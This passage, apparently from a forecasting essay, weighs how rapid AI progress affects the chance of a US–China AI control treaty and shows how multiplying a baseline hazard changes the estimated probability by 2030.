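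Faster AI progress has a less certain effect. It may frighten governments into negotiating, but it also increases the military and economic value of being ahead, so each side would give up more by accepting limits. An American president who thinks the country is a year ahead has less reason to stop than one who thinks the race is even. Rapid progress may also make a threshold that negotiators agreed on in spring out of date by autumn. A forecaster can reasonably raise the hazard for rapid progress, but should explain why fear would outweigh the incentive to stay ahead.

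If the hazard is *k* times as high throughout the period, a chance of *P* becomes 1 − (1 − *P*)<sup>*k*</sup>. Tripling the hazard of a control treaty raises the estimate for the start of 2030 from 4.5% to about 13%. Raising it to 50% would require a hazard about 15 times as high.

This doesn't fully answer the objection. The formula works with any multiplier, but we can't tell from the treaty record whether 3 or 15 is right, because no past negotiation concerned a technology that changed as quickly. Someone confident that a severe crisis is coming soon could defend a much higher forecast than the table gives. The disagreement would be about how likely the crisis is and how Washington and Beijing would respond, and adding more past treaties to the record would do little to settle either question.
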